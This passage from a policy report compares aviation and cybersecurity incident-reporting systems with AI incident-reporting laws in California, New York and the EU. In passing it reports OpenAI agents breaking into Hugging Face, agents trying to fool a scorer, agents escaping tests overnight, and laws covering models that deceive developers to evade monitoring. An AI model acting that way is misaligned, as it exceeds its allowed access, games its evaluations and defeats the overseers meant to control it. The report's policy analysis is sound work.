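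The system's overall effect on safety is equally hard to establish because, as NASA concedes, nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. NASA does credit the system with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

### What the reporter gains

Suppose a pilot misreads a sign on 1 June and taxis across a runway without clearance. A controller reports her, so the FAA finds out anyway. The FAA may record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

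- she broke the rule inadvertently and not deliberately;
- the event involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned ID strip proves that she filed the report. A separate rule bars the FAA from using the report itself against her, again with exceptions for crimes and accidents. Controllers have their own programme, so the waiver doesn't apply to them.

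The first condition covers fewer cases than it appears to. The NTSB hears pilots' appeals as well as investigating accidents. In a case described by the law firm Shackelford, it upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver didn't apply. A pilot who makes a conscious choice without meaning to break a rule may therefore not qualify for the waiver.

Immunity can't be the only reason people report. In 2018 AOPA said that about 42% of reports involved no rule violation. Those reporters had no penalty to avoid, and many presumably wanted someone to fix a hazard. Fear of punishment may still keep people from reporting their own mistakes.

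### Europe's duty to report

The NASA system doesn't replace compulsory reports, such as operators' accident notices to the NTSB. In the European Union, a single law covers both compulsory and voluntary reports.

Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff to report listed events that may pose a significant safety risk. They must report within 72 hours, normally to their own organisation, which then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. Staff may voluntarily report anything else they consider a hazard. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

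National authorities keep names out of their databases and send the records, in a compatible format, to the European Central Repository. Many organisations and countries therefore collect reports, but the records end up in one place. The records may not be used to assign blame or liability.

Because the employer usually knows who reported, the regulation protects staff from their employers as well as from the state. An employer may not punish someone on the basis of a report, and national authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only because someone reported it. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The American waiver is more generous in one respect, because it applies even when the FAA learned of the violation from somebody else.

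Even when the law requires reporting, the number of reports still depends on people's attitudes. Switzerland is outside the EU but applies the regulation. Its aviation office, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise in reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture.

### What airlines share and disclose

Pilots' reports can explain why something happened, but they can't show how often it happens. American aviation has a second programme to measure frequency, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. Airlines join voluntarily and sign agreements with MITRE that govern how it uses and protects their data.

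Airlines supply data recorded on routine flights, such as speed, altitude and control settings, along with safety reports from their own employees. A board of government and industry representatives decides which studies MITRE may do. The FAA gets combined findings, and the programme's rules bar the agency from using the data to punish an airline. An airline can compare its own record with the industry average but can't see a competitor's.

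Suppose the recorders show that 4% of landings on one runway begin too high and too fast, compared with 1% elsewhere. Each airline may land there too rarely to notice the pattern. The crews' reports then give the likely reason, such as controllers keeping arriving planes high to avoid other traffic. Analysts can calculate rates from the recorder data, which include uneventful landings, but not from NASA's reports.

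Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), airlines, manufacturers and other approved companies can also report their own violations. The company must report the violation promptly, before the FAA learns of it by other means. It must also stop the violation at once and agree to a lasting fix. In return, the FAA normally closes the case without a fine.

Leniency for companies that disclose violations works only if the regulator checks that the violations have stopped. This arrangement failed badly at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying some of them for days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and it later settled for $7.5 million.

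### How complete voluntary reporting can be

The best evidence that a mostly voluntary system can capture nearly all incidents comes from collisions between aircraft and wildlife. The 91% reporting rate that Wei and Heim cite comes from a 2015 study of the FAA's strike records from 1990 to 2013 by Richard Dolbeer, a scientist who advises the US Department of Agriculture. The figure is an estimate because nobody has a complete list of strikes to compare with the records.

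The estimate also covers only commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service, from 2009 to 2013, according to FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). For strikes that caused damage, the estimate was 93%. The rate is lower at general aviation airports, which mainly serve private and business planes.

Reporting seems to have improved over time. Between 2000 and 2024, reported strikes at certificated airports rose from 12.7 to 41.3 per 100,000 take-offs and landings, while damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people now report many collisions with small birds that they would once have ignored. Airports have also become better at keeping geese away, which may explain part of the fall in weight.

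In 2024 airport operations staff filed 63% of the reports, pilots 18% and air traffic staff 10%, and 16% of strikes had more than one type of report. The airport staff's share includes reports of carcasses they found, so a strike can enter the database even if the pilot never noticed it. Reports rose from 22,372 in 2024 to 24,447 in 2025, according to Al Bayan's *70 ألف اصطدام سنوياً.. خطر "طائر" يهدد صناعة الطيران*, which cites FAA data.

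According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2015), Dolbeer concluded that a general duty to report was unnecessary because there were already enough reports to track national trends. But the system he studied was partly mandatory. Since January 2012 the FAA has required its air traffic staff to report every bird strike they learn of, and 9% of reports in 2024 came through that channel. Being able to track trends is also a modest standard for AI. A national trend hardly changes if 9% of bird strikes go unreported, but a single unreported escape by an AI agent could have been the only warning.

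Bird strikes are also unusually easy to admit. They leave blood, feathers or a dent, and they're rarely the pilot's fault. The 91% therefore probably shows what voluntary reporting can achieve when the event is obvious and reporting it has little downside for the reporter. Few of the AI incidents of 2026 met either condition.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

SAFE is modeled on NASA's system, but under most AI proposals companies would report on themselves, which is closer to other kinds of aviation reporting.

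| Aviation channel | Who reports | Who receives it | Closest AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Individuals, by choice | A public body with no power to punish | None on a comparable scale |
| ASIAS | Airlines, by agreement | MITRE | The Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which shares selected findings |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | Companies, by choice | The regulator | Voluntary reports of control incidents to NIST and the NSA, neither of which regulates AI developers |
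| Regulation 376/2014 | Staff and their organisations, by law | National authorities, then a central repository | Serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act, a duty on companies and not on their staff |
| Accident investigation | Operators, by law | The NTSB | METR's study at OpenAI, by invitation |

An AI developer could let its engineers report directly to a neutral body, as pilots do. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of aviation employees. At OpenAI, people saw agents misbehaving in May, but their observations never reached the leaders who needed them. An outside analyst who received such reports might have recognised the warning.

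Immunity like the FAA's would do little for an AI engineer, however. A pilot reports partly to protect a licence that the FAA could suspend. An AI engineer has no licence, and is more likely to fear losing her job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. No safety agency can remove those risks on its own authority. The European ban on retaliation by employers comes closer to what she would need. Immunity from a regulator would not help her company much either, because its main worry is often a lawsuit from someone its model has harmed, and a regulator can't waive another person's claim.

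Pilots are also present at their own near misses, but an AI agent may break out of a test overnight with no human witness. A system that relies on witnesses will receive few reports of such incidents. A better model is the airport worwho reports a bird strike after finding a dead bird on the runway, since developers can also find evidence of incidents afterwards by searching old transcripts. Developers could go further and adopt something like ASIAS, with a neutral body running the same search across every company's records. Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts, so it gave some idea of the rate of serious incidents as well as their number. To compare rates between companies, the neutral body would also need to know how thoroughly each one logs its agents.

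Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to detect an attack that unfolds slowly. They also found no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents.

Settled definitions matter more when reporting is mandatory than when it is voluntary. NASA accepts reports of almost anything the reporter thinks unsafe, so it can tolerate vague terms, but a law that punishes failure to report can't. American aviation law defines an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so an operator seldom has to wonder whether one has happened. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal definition of October 2026 helps, but it depends on whether an agent's actions were "uninstructed", which is much harder to establish than damage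 to an aircraft.

The largest difference between aviation and AI may be the investigator. The NTSB has a legal right to evidence, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the organisations it studies. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, it issued urgent recommendations in March, held a three-day public hearing that summer and concluded its investigation around the first anniversary. METR, by contrast, had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the period METR could examine.

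The NTSB is also independent of the FAA, and in this case it found fault with airspace that the FAA itself managed. In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data, but it closed the helicopter route that crossed the airliner's path only after the collision.

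## Cybersecurity: voluntary sharing centres, a federal exchange and a reporting mandate

The US government's voluntary exchange for information on cyber threats lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, even though a 2015 law protected them from lawsuits over what they shared. By contrast, NASA has collected voluntary reports from aviation staff for 50 years. In 2022 Congress ordered companies in essential industries to report serious cyberattacks, but that requirement had not taken effect by early December 2026. Private sharing centres are older than both laws and work alongside them.

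### Sharing within one industry

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks opened one in 1999, and more than two dozen now exist. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes them as central hubs for infrastructure owners and operators in sectors such as water, finance and health care. The Space ISAC began in 2019, and its chair, Visner (2026), described its work to a House subcommittee in April.

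Most ISACs are non-profits that answer to their members. A company joins by signing a membership agreement, and many centres charge an annual fee that depends on the member's size or the services it wants. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, was free until its federal funding ended in September 2025 and now charges a fee. Fees give staff a reason to produce services members value, but they can keep out small organisations, such as rural water utilities.

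Suppose a bank finds a fake copy of its login page. It sends the address to the finance ISAC, whose analysts compare it with reports from other banks and warn the members. The bank also decides how far the information may travel, usually with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide:

- red: only the people who receive it directly;
- amber: the recipient's organisation and its clients, as far as they need to know (a stricter version leaves out the clients);
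- green: the wider security community, but not the public;
- clear: anyone.

The label has no legal force of its own. A membership agreement can require members to respect it, but the bank relies mostly on their wish to keep receiving information.

No federal agency certifies ISACs the way AHRQ lists patient safety organizations, so each centre sets its own entry conditions. No law requires the centres to combine their records. A member can usually read everything without contributing, and economists have modelled this problem.

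### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies' lawyers had several objections to sharing. Inspecting network traffic might break wiretap laws, exchanging data with competitors might break antitrust law, and a regulator might use the information against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed all of these. (Lawyers call it CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency CISA.)

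The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is a detail that helps identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a server that controls malicious software. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces the threat, such as a rule that blocks the address. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, companies that follow the Act's rules receive protection from liability and regulatory enforcement, the antitrust exemption and confidentiality. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the Act protects privilege. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

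The liability shield covers sharing information about an attack, but not the attack itself. If hackers steal a hospital's patient records and the hospital shares the address of the hackers' server, nobody can sue the hospital for sharing it, but the patients can still sue over the theft.

The same limit would matter for AI developers. The Act would probably have protected Hugging Face if it had privately circulated the server name it found in its evidence in July 2026. It would have protected OpenAI much less. A description of the software flaw its agents exploited would fit the definition of an indicator, but an explanation of why the agents tried to fool the scorer probably wouldn't. The Act also would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing over the break-in.

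### What participants in the exchange received

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to build a channel for this information. The department opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. CISA now runs it, and joining is free.

AIS depends on STIX, a standard language for describing threats in fields that software can read, and TAXII, a standard for moving those descriptions between computers. A power company that detects malicious software can send a STIX record containing the address the software contacts. AIS automatically checks the record for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a person. It hides the contributor's identity and makes the record available to other participants, whose security software can block the address without anyone reading a report.

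The records go into three collections, each with its own agreement. Federal agencies sign a multilateral information-sharing agreement to use the federal collection. Companies and other outside participants accept terms of use for the public collection, and can sign another agreement to join a smaller collaboration programme.

Speed was the main attraction, but many of the records weren't much use. The department's inspector general found little improvement in the quality of the information, partly because few participants contributed indicators of their own (DHS OIG, 2020). Two years later, the inspectors found that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them (reported in Defense One, 2022). For example, an IP address with no explanation might belong to an attacker who targets power stations or to a web host that thousands of innocent sites share, so a participant couldn't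 tell whether blocking it would stop an attack or cut off customers.

CISA later added a score to each record to help participants filter out doubtful ones. Officials told the inspectors that the volume of indicators was less of a problem than sorting them by industry. Some organisations ignored the unsorted data and used sets made for their own sector, which ISACs offer but AIS did not. Many commercial security products also did not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so participants might be unable to load good indicators into their own tools.

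### Why participation collapsed

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the annual figures. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
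| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants halved in 2021, while the volume of shared items held up until 2022 and then fell by more than 90%. The volume fell because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing over security concerns. The inspectors blamed the loss of participants mainly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them, according to The Record. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports the same findings, including a pause in outreach that CISA did not explain.

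Poor outreach explains why few newcomers replaced the organisations that left, but it explains less well why half of them left in a single year. The complaints about missing context date from 2019 and 2020, just before the drop in participation, so disappointment with the product may have mattered at least as much. The inspectors couldn't settle this because only 10 of the 135 participants they approached for the 2025 report replied, all of them private organisations. Those 10 found AIS useful, but participants who had given up on the service were presumably less likely to answer.

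The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a single security company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The company's share works out at roughly 4.4 million items in each collection, which suggests that the annual total counts the same items twice.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That figure somewhat overstates the cost per organization reached, because some participants are ISACs, which can pass the information on to many members. But a service with so few contributors is fragile, as the federal agency's departure showed.

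### What legal protection could and couldn't do

The Act's protections stayed in force from the start of AIS until September 2025, so a change in legal risk cannot explain why participation rose to 304 and then fell to 88. The evidence is even clearer for federal agencies, whose number fell from 52 to 18 although they have little to fear from antitrust suits or regulators. CISA officials told the inspectors that some agencies would share only with other agencies, and that others did not want to spend staff time preparing internal data for outsiders. Some thought they had nothing original to offer.

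The law still gave private companies' lawyers a reason to approve exchanges they might otherwise have blocked, including private exchanges that didn't use AIS. But according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*, federal inspectors found that competitive and legal concerns continued to hold back private sharing.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress did not revive it until 12 November, which provided a rough test of whether companies would share without it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, recalls experts' warnings that sharing would cease. Some companies said they would continue, while others wouldn't say whether they would. Cybersecurity Dive noted that companies that had stopped might not restart for an extension of only two months. These accounts suggest that some companies depended on the Act and others did not, but they don't show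 how much sharing stopped.

The cybersecurity experience is fairly discouraging for SAFE, the proposed AI exchange that offers no safe harbour. A law like the 2015 Act would remove one of the main objections to joining, but companies would still need staff to prepare the reports, and they would probably gradually leave if what they received in return didn't help their engineers.

### Why Congress passed a mandate

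The 2015 Act did not require companies to report attacks. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software maker whose customers included federal agencies. The government learned of the campaign because FireEye chose to disclose it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the American East Coast. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted the agency, which heard about the attack from the FBI.

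SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the move to compulsory reporting to these two cases, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine adding urgency. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It makes CISA a central hub with two main deadlines:

- a company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened;
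- it must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack itself did not qualify as a covered incident.

Companies must also send updates when they learn something new, so a first report can be short and uncertain.

Congress left the details to a rule that CISA would write. Under the 2024 proposal, a reportable incident must be "substantial", for example because it seriously disrupts operations or threatens safety. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). They would also have to keep relevant records for two years (Poireault, *US*, 2026). Most small businesses would be exempt. A company could skip the report to CISA if it had already sent a similar one to another federal agency that had a sharing agreement with CISA. At least 45 federal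 reporting requirements already exist, so the amount of paperwork the rule adds will depend largely on the number of these agreements.

### Protection for compulsory reports

CIRCIA protects the reports it requires. Nobody can use a report as evidence in court or obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody can sue a company merely for filing one. The protection extends to drafts and other documents created only to prepare the report. Regulators generally may not punish a company based on information obtained solely through its report. Organisations that report voluntarily get the same protections.

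Courts can still demand the original evidence, such as server logs, as they can with patient safety organizations. But CIRCIA explicitly protects reports to CISA, which avoids much of the dispute hospitals have had over compulsory reports.

Companies that stay silent are treated more harshly. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it learns through the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. A company with something embarrassing to disclose is therefore safer if it reports on time. The 2015 Act has no comparable provision.

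CISA must also publish anonymous findings from the reports every quarter, so the law lets others learn from attacks as well as keeping the government aware of them. Nobody can yet judge whether those findings will be more useful than the indicators that AIS distributed.

CIRCIA would only partly fit AI incidents, because it requires the organisation that was attacked to report. If the rule had covered Hugging Face in July 2026, the company would have had to report the break-in within 72 hours, which might have helped CISA trace the agents to OpenAI sooner. OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to another company. It might have had to report the damage to its own systems, but only if it belonged to a covered sector and the damage was substantial.

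### Both laws in late 2026

CISA's final rule was due in October 2025. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* records a new target of May 2026. CISA then had to postpone public meetings planned for March and April because the department's funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The meetings took place in June, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, treat them as a sign of how the agency might revise the proposal. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the next target, September, which CISA also missed.

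On 1 October the rule went to the Office of Management and Budget for the last major review before publication. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), it is expected to take effect in early 2027. There was no public sign of the final text by early December, more than four and a half years after the law passed.

The 2015 Act's protections were in force in early December, but only until the 11th. Since they lapsed in 2025, Congress has renewed them for months at a time. The extension that began in November 2025 ran out on 30 January 2026. The next took effect on 3 February, ran until 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Retroactive cover helps a company that kept sharing during a gap, but its lawyers could not have counted on it at the time.

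The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations backed the provision in a 1 November letter. The Senate's version had stalled after a July vote to begin debate failed for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

Companies also lost a separate protection for joint meetings with the government in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the advisory council that provided it. In February 2026, FDD wrote that companies still didn't know whether the planned replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same legal protection.

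### The AI centre that has not opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would help AI companies exchange warnings about threats such as autonomous malware and weaknesses in models.

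IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for sharing this information through existing centres. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the argument has some merit. A bank attacked through an AI tool can already report to a finance ISAC, and a second centre might receive the same report or never receive it. But an ISAC that serves one industry would not see that the same faulty model had caused problems in a bank, a hospital and a power company.

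In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timetable. He shared the worry about duplicating private efforts, and he also wanted to avoid a design so unattractive that the industry would build its own centre. There has been no public sign of a launch since. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE six months after he spoke.

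The government opened a different AI exchange in the meantime. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced on 14 July and run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Companies can voluntarily use it to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws with the help of advanced AI. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws and removes duplicates, but it does not take incident reports. If an AI agent broke into a company through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle could handle the flaw, but the account of what the agent did would have to go elsewhere.

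CISA's role is uncertain. Under the voluntary federal practices of October 2026, accounts of control incidents go to NIST and the NSA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the administration had left CISA out of its public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA.

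On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 Act, which already provides part of that protection, was due to expire 29 days later.

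## Reporting required by law: California, New York and the European Union

By November 2026, some developers already had a legal duty to report AI incidents, while federal officials were still discussing national standards for the reports. California has required reports since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union imposes two separate duties, one for general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems. The first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it to the state.

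### The four incidents that count in California

The California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

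- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model);
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

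A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

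The second form of incident therefore presumably requires harm on that scale, while the first and third require at least one injury. If a model copied its own weights to a server abroad and nobody was hurt, neither the first form nor the third would apply. The developer would have to report the copying only if the model had used deception and the episode also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

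### What happens to a California report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The most urgent warnings may therefore go first to people with no experience of AI models.

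The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. For most of the four forms, that means someone has already been hurt. The rule is useful while a disaster is unfolding but does little to prevent one.

Members of the public, including victims and outside researchers, can also submit reports. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The Office or the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

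That exemption is weaker than the protection for compulsory cyber reports under the federal law CIRCIA. SB 53 has no rule that keeps a report out of court, and it preserves everyone's existing legal rights. The Attorney General can also sue a company that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. The same official may both handle the reports and bring the cases, the mixture of learning and accountability that Wei and Heim warn about.

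The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could include some of what the incident definition doesn't cover, such as an agent that keeps finding ways out of its test environment. But the developer writes them, and the law doesn't require the Office to analyse them or follow up on them.

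SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

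This resembles the European aviation rule that stops employers from punishing staff who report. But it might not have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, because the staff who saw agents misbehaving would have needed to suspect a catastrophic risk, and a quarterly briefing could easily have come after the July break-in.

### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of a critical safety incident, four items on the form and 24-hour rule as California's law. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the companies have their headquarters.

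The New York and California laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find strong signs of an incident on a Monday but don't finish their analysis until the following Monday, the New York deadline would pass on Thursday. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. SB 53 doesn't define that word, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until the analysis was complete. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided whether to report.

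Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, with more staff due to join, and that the department's technology specialists were already working on the law. Large developers will share the cost of running the scheme, so DIGIT's budget should depend less on yearly political decisions than CISA's does.

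Large developers must also register. From January, they may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their owners and three contact people, and late filers face a fine of $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal. Having named contacts can matter during an incident. In July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the breach as an ordinary customer, three days before either company knew they were dealing with the same incident.

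DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The reports stay exempt from public records requests after the transfer. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

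DIGIT can also make rules, which may matter more than the deadline. In its current guidance, DIGIT tells large developers to file their summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless it agrees to a different schedule. The Act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore ask for a root-cause analysis without new legislation. It is less clear whether it could also require reports of near misses, because the statute defines an incident.

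### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
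- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than California's, since a single ruined building might qualify. But it still requires harm, so near misses don't count.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider must report to the national authority of the country where the incident happened, within two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. It may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must also investigate and correct the problem.

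Article 73 and the main requirements for high-risk systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its date. However, the postponed part includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

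Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the May agreement did not postpone it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

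The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Neither American law requires follow-up, although both allow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined to sign it, so it has the same duty under Article 55 but no agreed timetable.

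The five-day deadline is hard to interpret because the Act's definition doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. Signatories may have to report any serious breach their model causes. Or they may have to report a breach only if it also leads to one of the four listed harms, in which case the code only shortens the deadline for those breaches.

| | California | New York | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
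|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 | August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers active in the state | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incident | Serious incident |
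| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office | National authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Highest fine for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Set by member states |

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the three laws

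On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the Office's spokesperson, who said the law wasn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

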